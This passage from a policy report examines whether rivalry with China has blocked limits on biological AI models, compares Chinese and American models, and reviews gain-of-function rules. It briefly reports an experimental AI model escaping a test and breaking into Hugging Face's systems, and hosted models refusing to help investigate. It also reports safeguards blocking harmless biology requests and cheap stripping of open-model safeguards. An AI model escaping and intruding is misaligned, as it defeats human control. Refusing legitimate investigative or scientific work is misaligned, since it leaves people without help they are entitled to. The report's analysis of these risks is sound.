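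The lower threshold made sense because a rule written for chatbots would have missed every biological model, but it still missed nearly all of them, including most of the widely used ESM-2 family. Halstead doubts that computing power is a good guide to how dangerous a biological tool is. The rule also applied to companies, while universities build most of these models. It might not have covered Arc, a nonprofit that released Evo 2 a month after the rule ended.

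Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of others on unrelated subjects. Three days later he signed a new AI order that described the old policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and made "global AI dominance" the goal. That is race framing, although the new order did not name China. Trump also had a party motive, since Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which they accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas".

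The biological threshold ended because the new administration revoked the whole order. There is no sign that anyone in the administration considered the threshold separately, or thought that reports on two or three models would help China.

### How common are safeguards?

Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 3.2% of the 1,196 models in its survey. This figure overstates how common safeguards are among biological models, because the survey includes general-purpose models. Of the leading general-purpose models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Based on Epoch AI's percentages, about 17 biological models had any safeguard, and about six of those were trained on filtered data. Only 3% of all the models had a reported risk assessment or test for dangerous abilities before release.

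The survey may have missed a few safeguards, because Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the information from papers. People checked every safeguard it found, but not every paper where it found none. A low number of safeguards is only partly a concern, since many of these models do things like predict how a drug binds to a protein and probably don't need any.

The Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is better for judging how many models need limits. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains the method. The researchers found 1,131 tools by searching the literature and asking experts, and identified 367 that might be at the frontier. They picked 57 of these to represent different tasks and designs, then scored each on how useful it could be for misuse and how mature and available it was.

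RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools it assessed "Red", the level at which the researchers recommend action, and another 15 "Amber". More than 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, were open source and so could no longer be withdrawn. The 57 were among the most advanced tools, so the share rated Red can't be applied to biological tools as a whole. The index suggests that fairly few tools are worrying, and a rule aimed at those would not affect most biologists.

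RAND is building an observatory to keep the index up to date and a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own tools, but neither will require developers to do anything.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Developing a biological weapon is a crime, with or without AI. Beyond that, the American rules that come closest to covering biological AI models are state laws on general-purpose AI models.

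California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

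These laws probably cover the more urgent danger. Harvard's Belfer Center thinks the most immediate risk is AI that lowers the barriers for less skilled people, and general-purpose models do much of that. But SB 53 applies only to models designed for a wide range of tasks and trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Evo 2 meets neither condition. The law would cover a general-purpose model that designs proteins, such as GPT-6.

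Even these rules are under threat. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides some state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws.

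Congress can preempt state AI laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would do so. The draft would also put existing federal AI programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Two of those three are central to California's law.

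The bill has since begun to change. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal law does. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so a bill that overrode all the state laws looks less likely than it did in the summer.

### Who has given China as a reason?

The clearest examples of race framing come from the campaign against state AI laws. In November 2025 Trump wrote on Truth Social that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Executive Order 14365 refers to a race with "adversaries" and continues: "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation."

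A president has used the race with China as an argument against a group of laws that includes the main state rules on AI and biological weapons. The argument has not worked very well so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and California passed SB 53 two months later, after years of warnings about China.

It is much harder to find examples about biological AI models. The published objections to limits on them are mostly about cost, fairness to scientists and doubts about the danger. The closest thing to a competition argument comes from people who want limits. Bloomfield and colleagues write that other leading countries must adopt similar rules to prevent "regulatory arbitrage", since open data moves easily around the world. They conclude that the United States should seek international agreement, not that it should do nothing. (Someone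 else could use the same fact to argue that American limits would just help Chinese developers.)

Supporters of limits have also used the language of the race. Romney's bill for reviewing powerful models was called the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It was introduced in the last month of a Congress, when bills almost never pass, so its failure is little evidence about whether the tactic works.

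### Scientists who want the tools to stay open

Many people who build biological AI models oppose restrictions for reasons unrelated to China. They argue that openness makes everyone safer, because software that might help someone alter a toxin can also help others design an antitoxin, a diagnostic test or a treatment, and because defenders far outnumber attackers.

Rosetta Commons describes evidence on both sides. In one set of experiments, people with little biological training used general-purpose models to match or beat PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting virology protocols. In a separate study, novices with such models did not do significantly better at physical laboratory tasks than novices with ordinary internet resources. When researchers made proteins that AI had redesigned to evade DNA screening, the simple proteins often still worked but the enzymes failed. This evidence suggests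 that AI has so far helped people more with knowing what to do than with doing it.

Some security specialists are also more hopeful. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity for the FBI, writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat. But Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national-security experts in which 70% thought AI already made a biological weapon meaningfully more likely, or would within two to three years.

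The argument from defence is strong against broad restrictions but weaker against narrow ones. A vaccine researcher could still use a dangerous model after an identity check, and neither Carter and Butchello nor Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict most tools or data. Defence is also sometimes slower than attack. A laboratory can design an antibody in days, but it takes months to test one and make enough for a country. Supporters of openness reasonably reply that narrow rules tend to expand, and that a scientist in a poor country may find even a simple identity check hard to pass.

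Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the data proposal, accepts that the danger is uncertain, but told Axios that "it's worth trying to prevent" the worst case even without knowing when it might happen. Most of the disagreement is about how much inconvenience to accept to guard against something that may never happen, and more experiments will only partly settle it.

### Why has so little happened?

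Nearly all the leading general-purpose AI models have safeguards, including those made by OpenAI, which has repeatedly invoked China. Academic biologists have much less reason to care whether America beats China, yet they almost never add safeguards to their models. We would expect the opposite pattern if race framing were the main reason that biological AI models lack safeguards. The comparison is imperfect because the companies also have more money, run their models on their own servers and face more public pressure. It still suggests that a developer's resources and habits matter more than talk of a race.

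Safeguards were also rare before Trump returned to office. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reports that fewer than 3% of models in an earlier survey had any safeguard, about the same as the 3.2% among models released since September 2024. The two surveys covered somewhat different kinds of model, but there is no sign of a sharp drop in safeguards after the US government began to talk about dominance.

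Comparing countries would be a better test. The tools in the Global Risk Index come from 76 countries, most of which are not in a serious race with China. If American developers used fewer safeguards than British or German ones working on similar models, race framing would be a more plausible cause. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. Epoch AI has the data but shares the details of safeguards only on request, to avoid helping people misuse the models.

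Biological AI models come from hundreds of laboratories, which are harder for a government to negotiate with than five AI companies. Halstead thinks this makes self-regulation less likely to succeed and legal rules harder to enforce. A graduate student who publishes a model may have no lawyer and no budget for checking users, and may move to another job a year later.

Legislators have another reason to wait, which is that the safeguards are weak. A law requiring developers to filter their data would be hard to defend when someone can cheaply reverse the filter. Managed access is more robust, but scientists would have to give up the openness that helps them get cited and promoted. And nobody has yet caused an outbreak with a biological AI model, so Congress has had no disaster to prompt it to pass a bill.

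These causes would probably have been enough without any talk of China. Of the main proposals for biological AI models, only the reporting rule reached the point where an official had to accept or reject it, and it ended along with a much larger order. The companies that lobby hardest about the race have little at stake in small academic models, so they had no need to fight limits on them. For the same reason, nobody with much money was lobbying for limits either.

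Compared with limits on biological models, race framing has probably done more damage to rules on general-purpose models. The White House has spent a year trying to remove the state laws on those models, citing the race as a reason. Race framing may also have made legislators reluctant to propose anything for biological models, though the other obstacles would have discouraged them too. If scientists developed a safeguard that was cheap and hard to undo, most of those obstacles would shrink, and Congress's response would show much more clearly what the China argument can block.

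## Would American limits only hand the field to Chinese developers?

Opponents of limits on AI often argue that they would weaken the United States without making anyone safer, because users would simply turn to Chinese models. Applied to biological AI models, the argument goes like this:

1. Chinese developers have tools equivalent to the American ones, or soon will.
2. They will release these tools openly.
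3. If American tools become harder to get, both researchers and people who want to cause harm will switch to the Chinese ones.
4. The United States will then have lost influence over the field and gained no safety.

People usually make this argument about AI in general. In July 2026, when officials were considering measures that could cut Americans off from Chinese open models, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies objected. They wrote that American start-ups would face higher costs and fewer choices "while foreign competitors retain access to the full global market". JP Schnapper-Casteras, a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, quotes their letter in an article for the Atlantic Council, a think tank. He concludes that the best response to capable Chinese models is "not to make US developers less capable". Both were defending the freedom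 to use Chinese models, but the same reasoning counts against limits on American ones.

In biology, talk of a race is mostly about data. In *Data Deficits*, a biologist who blogs as alexwasburne argues that better algorithms alone won't "help the United States beat China in the Bio-AI race", because of an imbalance between the data Americans export and the data they import. NSCEB (2026), the congressional biotechnology commission, similarly warns that China treats biological data as a strategic resource for training AI and the United States does not yet. Both arguments are reasons to collect more data, but they are reasons to reject limits on models only if the four steps above hold.

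### How good are Chinese biological AI models?

The best-known Chinese biological AI model is probably Protenix, from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. It predicts the structures of proteins and of the other molecules that attach to them. ByteDance modelled it on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 and released the first version in January 2025. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance said that Protenix-v1, released in February 2026, was the first open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 while matching its model size, computing budget and training data cutoff.

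American researchers have since tested Protenix themselves. In *Blitz*, Mathew, Kumara and colleagues (2026) compared it with AlphaFold 3 and the American model Boltz-2 on about 2,300 structures. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1 on how well the distances between atoms matched the real ones, with a penalty for physically impossible shapes. The OpenDDE Project's *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) describes a harder test, predicting how antibodies attach to their targets in 164 recently published structures.

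| Model | Origin | Accuracy on about 2,300 structures | Success on antibodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind | 0.862 | – |
| Protenix | ByteDance, China | 0.856 | 50% |
| Boltz-2 | United States | 0.850 | – |
| ESMFold2 | United States | – | 51% |
| Boltz-1 | United States | – | 25% |
| OpenFold3 | United States | – | 22% |

Protenix is therefore about as good as the best American models that anyone can download. The order depends on the measure. In Mathew and colleagues' test, Protenix was better than Boltz-2 at placing small molecules such as drugs, but Boltz-2's placements were more often physically valid. The OpenDDE Project's own model came first in the antibody test, with 66%. The project had a reason to choose a test that suited its own model, but no obvious reason to favour Protenix over the American models.

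Protenix is also part of a larger research effort at ByteDance. The company has released PXDesign, software for designing proteins, and *SeedFold* (Zhou and Lu, 2025), a paper by its researchers, describes a separate model for predicting structures. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that the company has expanded its work on AI and biology.

China has large genome models too. In October 2025, BGI-Research and Zhejiang Lab launched Genos, which has 10 billion parameters and can read up to a million base pairs at once. China Daily's *Chinese institutes launch powerful AI model to find disease-causing gene mutations* (2025) repeats a description of Genos as the first "deployable" genome model of its size. That claim depends heavily on what "deployable" means, because Evo 2 is four times larger and came out eight months earlier. *Beyond Conditional Computation* (2026) introduces another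 Chinese model, Gengram-10B, which was trained on about 2% as much data as Evo 2. Its developers report that it still beat Evo 2 at some tasks, such as classifying the DNA of primates and other mammals.

China may be ahead in model size, but size is a poor guide to ability in this field. Epoch AI names xTrimo, from the Chinese company BioMap, as one of the largest biology-specific models, with 100 billion parameters to Evo 2's 40 billion. However, the United States has a larger share of the notable models in Epoch AI's survey than of all the models surveyed.

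These comparisons are weak evidence of the abilities that most worry biosecurity specialists. Predicting the shape of an antibody or recognising primate DNA is useful for medicine, but a model could excel at both and be no help in making a virus more transmissible. Even leading models still do badly at the more worrying tasks. NTI found that they are poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

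Chinese developers have equivalent tools for predicting structures and, in part, for reading genomes. Tools with the most dangerous abilities may not exist anywhere yet. A limit on those abilities could therefore take effect before a Chinese substitute existed, although nobody knows how long one would take to appear.

### Will Chinese developers keep releasing their models?

Protenix-v1 has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use it, including companies, so it is more open than AlphaFold 3.

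Chinese policy has encouraged open-source AI. A 2026 report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China notes that China's State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize the opportunity "to encourage open-source". But in the same speech he called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI secure, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

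There are some signs that China's AI models won't stay open. NTI reports that Alibaba may be moving from open models to closed ones to make money. The House chairs write that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Z.ai (Zhipu) delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) concludes that government support has played a substantial role in China's open models but might not continue.

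These examples are all general-purpose models, which are expensive to train and which companies hope to sell. A university that trains a small protein model has much less reason to keep it closed. But the most advanced biological AI models may still close because they depend on private data. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company owned by Google's parent, attributes the performance of its newest system, IsoDDE, to unpublished data and methods. Boltz has agreed to train models on Pfizer's data. NTI expects such arrangements to concentrate the best abilities in well-resourced companies, and it sees similar trends in China.

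Isomorphic Labs and the biotechnology company Nabla don't let outsiders use their latest models at all, and presumably think this helps them compete. This weakens the idea that closing a model means giving up the field. An open release helps a country's tools become the ones everybody builds on, but it isn't the only way to lead.

A change of policy in Beijing would also not end access to models that are already public, such as Protenix-v1, because anyone can keep a copy. The argument that American limits would cede ground to Chinese developers is therefore strongest for abilities that an open Chinese model already has, and more speculative for future abilities.

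### Would researchers switch?

AlphaFold 3 offers a small natural experiment, because its licence stops companies from downloading the weights for commercial work. Researchers at Microsoft left it out when comparing other models with their own because they lacked a suitable licence. They instead used two versions of Protenix and several other open models, including Boltz-1, ESMFold2 and OpenFold3 (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026, *BioEmu2*).

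Researchers do switch models when a limit gets in their way, sometimes to a Chinese one. But most of the named alternatives were American, and a limit on one developer mainly helps its nearest competitors, which may be in the same country. Chinese developers would take over the field only if the United States restricted most of its good open models at once.

China doesn't yet supply the models that biologists most often build on. Epoch AI lists the four most common starting points as ESM-2, ProtBERT, AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2, none of which is Chinese. But the list may understate how popular Chinese models have become. Its data covers models released since September 2024, and scientists can take a year or two to publish work based on a new model.

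Americans have adopted Chinese general-purpose models much more visibly. The House chairs' report of November 2026 found that American businesses increasingly use them because they are "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems". The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the three used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairs think much of the use is hard to track because a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and put it in another product.

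These companies chose Chinese models mainly because of price and performance. No safety rule had made the American models unavailable. The chairs also found that no American open model could compete at the price customers wanted. This suggests that a country can lose users to cheap foreign models without adopting any limits.

Other adoption figures should be read with care. The Y Combinator letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who answered used open models in their products, but open models can be American. Some Chinese models also attract little interest. CAISI found that, a month after its release, China's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from the website Hugging Face as China's DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

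Safeguards have driven at least one legitimate user to a Chinese model. According to preliminary accounts described by Schnapper-Casteras, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with AI models that run on their developers' servers, but these refused to help, so it used a Chinese open model on its own machines. NTI's interviews suggest that biologists have similar trouble, since safeguards on general-purpose models often block harmless requests. A biologist with an urgent problem might well turn to a Chinese open model too.

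### Would misusers switch?

Someone who wants to make a weapon has a stronger motive to find a model without safeguards. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* tested what was then probably the most capable open model. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured how readily GLM-5.2 answered more than how useful its answers were.

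In tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both good and harmful purposes, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI judged the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks. A CNAS article (2026) drawing on five CAISI reports calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak".

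Better refusals would help only a little. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, and the House chairs put the cost of doing this to one of Z.ai's models at a few thousand dollars. American open models have the same weakness. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), researchers at Peking University found that most of the 32 language models they tested complied with requests for toxin-like proteins, and that how risky a model's output was depended more on its ability in biology than on how often it refused.

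This makes the gap in ability important. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It had earlier found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the best open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025.

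Headlines both overstate and understate the gap between American and Chinese models, which may be smaller or larger in biology. A day after its release in July 2026, China's Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's best model on a popular coding ranking. But when the American and British institutes tested it on 41 hacking tasks, it never managed the most severe kind of attack, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged about 20 successes. The House chairs wrote that nobody could any longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind, but their main example was a Chinese model that matched an American one from five months earlier.

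Some misusers probably wouldn't switch to Chinese models. The users who hid their countries while asking Claude for help with pathogens or toxins could have downloaded a Chinese model, and Anthropic would have had no account to close. Perhaps Claude was better, or running a large model themselves was too expensive or difficult. They may also have used Chinese models, which nobody would have seen. Five cases are too few to estimate what share of misusers would switch.

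For specialised biological AI models, the share is even harder to guess. Someone who knows how to use a protein model can presumably find another one. A less skilled person might need a general-purpose model to help choose and run a protein model, and could also ask it for a substitute.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The benefit of an American limit depends partly on how many misusers could switch to Chinese models. The safety gained is the misuse the limit would prevent if nobody could switch, multiplied by the share of misusers who can't, plus the value of delaying those who can. The net benefit is that gain minus the value of the research lost.

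Suppose a narrow limit covers only the few models most useful for making a virus worse. Over two years, it would prevent 80 units of expected harm if nobody could switch to other models, but it would also block research worth 5 units. A broad limit on all biological AI models would prevent 100 units of harm and block research worth 60. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

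Suppose half of misusers can switch, but have to wait six months for an equivalent Chinese model. The narrow limit stops the other half for the full two years, which is worth 40 units. For a quarter of that time, it also stops those who switch, which is worth another 10. Subtracting the 5 units of lost research leaves a net benefit of 45. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Misusers who switch | Narrow limit, Chinese model six months away | Narrow limit, Chinese model available now | Broad limit, Chinese model six months away | Broad limit, Chinese model available now |
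|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 75 | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 45 | 35 | 2.5 | −10 |
| 90% | 21 | 3 | −27.5 | −50 |
| 100% | 15 | −5 | −35 | −60 |

If a Chinese equivalent is already available, the broad limit does more harm than good once more than 40% of misusers switch to it, while the narrow limit remains worthwhile until about 94% do. If the equivalent is still six months away, the narrow limit is worthwhile even if everyone eventually switches.

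The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the models are. If the expected harm were a tenth as large, the broad limit would lose 50 units even if nobody could switch to a Chinese model. At that level of harm, the narrow limit would barely break even with half of misusers switching after six months. Someone who thinks biological AI models pose little risk therefore has a good argument against most limits without mentioning China.

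Delay might also be worth less in biology than is assumed in the table. Software companies can use a few months' warning to fix flaws before attackers have a new tool. NTI notes that biological vulnerabilities are much harder to patch, since a new vaccine takes a long time to develop and deliver. But a delay would be more valuable if another protection were coming soon. The federal screening policy for synthetic DNA takes full effect in October 2027, so an attacker who had to wait until 2028 for a model might find it harder to buy the DNA.

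### What if scientists can switch too?

The calculation assumes that scientists who lose an American model stop that part of their work. If they can switch models as easily as misusers can, less research is lost. For example, if 90% of both groups immediately switch to an equivalent Chinese model, the broad limit prevents 10 units of harm and loses research worth 6 units. That is a net benefit of 4, compared with the net loss of 50 in the table.

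More generally, if scientists and misusers switch to Chinese tools at the same rate and without delay, a limit's benefits and harms shrink in the same proportion. Switching can then make a limit nearly pointless, but it can't make a good limit do more harm than good. The argument that limits cede ground to China needs a further claim, either that scientists find it harder to switch than misusers do, or that the United States loses something else when its scientists use Chinese tools.

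Scientists could easily find it harder than attackers to use Chinese models. A university or drug company may forbid Chinese software on security grounds, but such rules wouldn't stop a terrorist. Washington could make this worse by restricting American biological AI models while also banning Chinese ones. American scientists would then have neither, and attackers could still download the Chinese models. Officials have considered measures that could effectively ban Chinese open models in general, so this combination is possible, although nobody seems to have proposed it for biology.

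The loss of influence is harder to measure. People who build on an American model inherit its developer's decisions, such as Arc Institute's choice to leave certain viruses out of Evo 2. If they built on Chinese models instead, American developers would have less say over which safeguards become normal. But American developers have made little use of this influence so far, since few biological AI models have safeguards.

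Some politicians want more American open models because they worry about influence. The House chairs' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China's investigation, describes the aim as sparing American companies a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

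This race framing pushes towards openness, which would suit most biological AI models, since most are probably harmless. But the chairs also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open Chinese model. The same would be true of an open American one. The chairs could support open American models for customer service and still want an exception for a model that helps design viruses.

### Objections to the ceding-ground argument

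Chinese developers can also download open American weights, so if the United States is in a race with China, giving away its best models is a poor way to protect its lead. The House chairs themselves found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. If that is true, withholding a model could slow Chinese developers as well as American users.

Protenix is a good reason to doubt that the effect would be large. ByteDance built this comparable model from the published description of AlphaFold 3, even though Google DeepMind had restricted the weights. To keep a method from a competent rival, a developer would probably have to withhold the scientific paper too, which would slow everyone's research. Withholding only the weights is more useful against someone who can run a model but can't rebuild one.

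Supporters of limits also reply that the rules could be narrow. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an essay hosted by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, recommends starting with models trained with enormous computing power on large amounts of biological data, and smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible. Its example is new evidence linking a virus's genes to its capacity to spread. The essay argues that this would leave most academic research alone.

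Much of the argument about China doesn't apply to the rule for sensitive data, because if few people have the data, a Chinese developer probably can't train an equivalent model either. Guerra makes a similar point about drug companies, whose private data and tools are already restricted, and she worries more about open tools and data from universities. The rule for computing power is less useful because no specialised biological AI model comes near its suggested threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Biden's order used for general-purpose models.

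However, scarce data is only a temporary protection, because China is collecting its own and a clever developer can sometimes manage with less. The OpenDDE Project says its open model matches IsoDDE, which Isomorphic Labs built with private data and had announced only months earlier, though the project's own chart still shows OpenDDE somewhat behind. The delay from a narrow limit might therefore last months rather than years, but the example with invented numbers suggests that a few months can be enough if the limit has only small downsides.

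The remaining objection is that a leading country can set norms that others follow. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith argues that no country gains from the spread of dangerous open models, and that the United States should work on common standards both alone and with others, including China. Such a norm may be emerging in cybersecurity. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026, and a few months later Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

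Nobody has shown that Z.ai was following Anthropic's example. It may have feared its own government, or legal trouble. If the delay was a sign of caution, that caution didn't last long, because by November the House chairs were describing the weights of its newest model as public. The larger problem for biology is that the United States has no norm of restraint for China to copy. American academics rarely restrict their own models, so their example is unlikely to lead Chinese academics to restrict theirs.

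### Where the argument works and where it fails

The argument is strongest against broad limits on tools that already have good Chinese substitutes. The table applies it to the main kinds of limit.

| Limit | Does the ceding-ground argument hold? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding ordinary structure-prediction models | Yes | Protenix is free and about as accurate |
| Restricting all biological AI models | Mostly | Much research would suffer, and many misusers could switch |
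| Withholding models trained on scarce data about dangerous viruses | No, at least at first | Chinese developers would need similar data |
| Safeguards on general-purpose models run on companies' servers | Partly | Chinese open models answer more questions, but are some months behind |
| Reporting or testing before release | Mostly no | Researchers keep nearly all their tools, if the tests are quick |
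| Screening DNA orders | No | A Chinese model can't supply the DNA |

Legislators could also write this argument into a rule, so that a limit on a biological AI model would lapse once testers confirmed that an equally capable open model existed abroad. American export law already has a similar procedure for relaxing controls on products that foreign buyers can easily get elsewhere. The United States would keep whatever delay it could get, and American scientists would not have to go without a tool that everyone else had. But someone would have to test the foreign models for dangerous abilities, and attackers would learn from the published results which one to download.

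## Has rivalry with China blocked or driven limits on risky research?

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how it might evolve. It is a useful comparison for biological AI models because American politicians who are hostile to China have often wanted to restrict this research, while in AI, hostility to China usually comes with calls for fewer rules.

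### What the 2025 order did

In Executive Order 14292 of May 2025, which also covers DNA screening, President Trump told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function work in "countries of concern (e.g., China)" and in other countries with inadequate oversight. He also told them to suspend such work in the United States, at least until a new policy was ready. The White House science office (OSTP) had 120 days to revise or replace the Biden administration's 2024 policy on risky research.

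The order defines dangerous work mainly by its results. It covers experiments that could have serious consequences for society and that are intended to produce, or do produce, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), Trump accuses the Biden administration of approving research money for China and other countries where the United States has little oversight. Trump has long blamed COVID-19 on a laboratory in Wuhan, a claim many scientists dispute. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), names China and Iran as places where funding would end.

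In the order, Trump blamed China for safety failures, and a restriction on research is a natural response to that. Strictly speaking, this is neither race framing nor threat framing, because he did not ask Americans to beat China at virology or accuse China of attacks.

The order also calls for the United States to remain the global leader in biotechnology. Officials apparently saw no conflict, because they did not think this research helped a country lead. At the signing, Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said the research "does not protect us from pandemics", according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). When the replacement policy came out, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said in a VOA editorial that the policy would put safety first "while ensuring America remains the global leader" in biomedical research.

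### The policy of July 2026

OSTP missed its deadline in September 2025, and Reason reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virology. The government released the new policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier policies had mostly required extra review. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya called the ban the first explicit prohibition. The policy keeps the order's seven outcomes and also covers experiments with a substantial risk of producing one of them unintentionally.

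Before applying for funding, scientists must state in writing whether their work meets or might meet the definition. If it might, they and a committee at their institution weigh the risks and benefits. An independent government board then reviews any such project an agency is considering funding, normally within 90 days, to make sure it will not turn into the prohibited kind. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists said did not need review.

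If an experiment unexpectedly produces a dangerous result, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that break the rules face the same loss of funding as under the DNA screening policy. Officials can ask for a faster review when a project responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, so security arguments can speed up risky work as well as stop it.

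The policy restricts research in China more broadly than the order did. The order ended funding for research there if it was dangerous gain-of-function work or could reasonably pose some other threat. The policy bars federal money for all life-science research conducted in a country of concern, even safe work such as a study of rice genetics in Beijing.

The policy is much weaker on privately funded research. An estimated quarter of American human-pathogen research has no federal funding, and the policy bans none of it. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but the government only encourages other institutions to adopt similar checks. Trump's order had demanded a strategy for private research within 180 days. More than a year later, the policy's drafters wrote that a working group would explore the question and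 that stopping all such research would take legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the United States has no overarching federal laboratory-safety law with enforceable penalties.

Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists.

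### What the critics said

虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science, describes the 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 and has not allowed to resume. About half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Some of the others study human antibodies against deadly viruses and don't use the pathogens directly.

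Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Science that the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks the government means to discourage all research on infectious disease. She points out that scientists do experiments because they often can't predict what those experiments will produce.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the ban would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on facilities and training to make the research safer. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* had made a similar complaint in May 2025, while welcoming other parts of the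 order.

These critics mostly worried that the country would be less prepared for disease. Nobody in the reports by Science and CIDRAP argued that China would get ahead, a familiar argument in AI policy.

### Does a ban just move the work?

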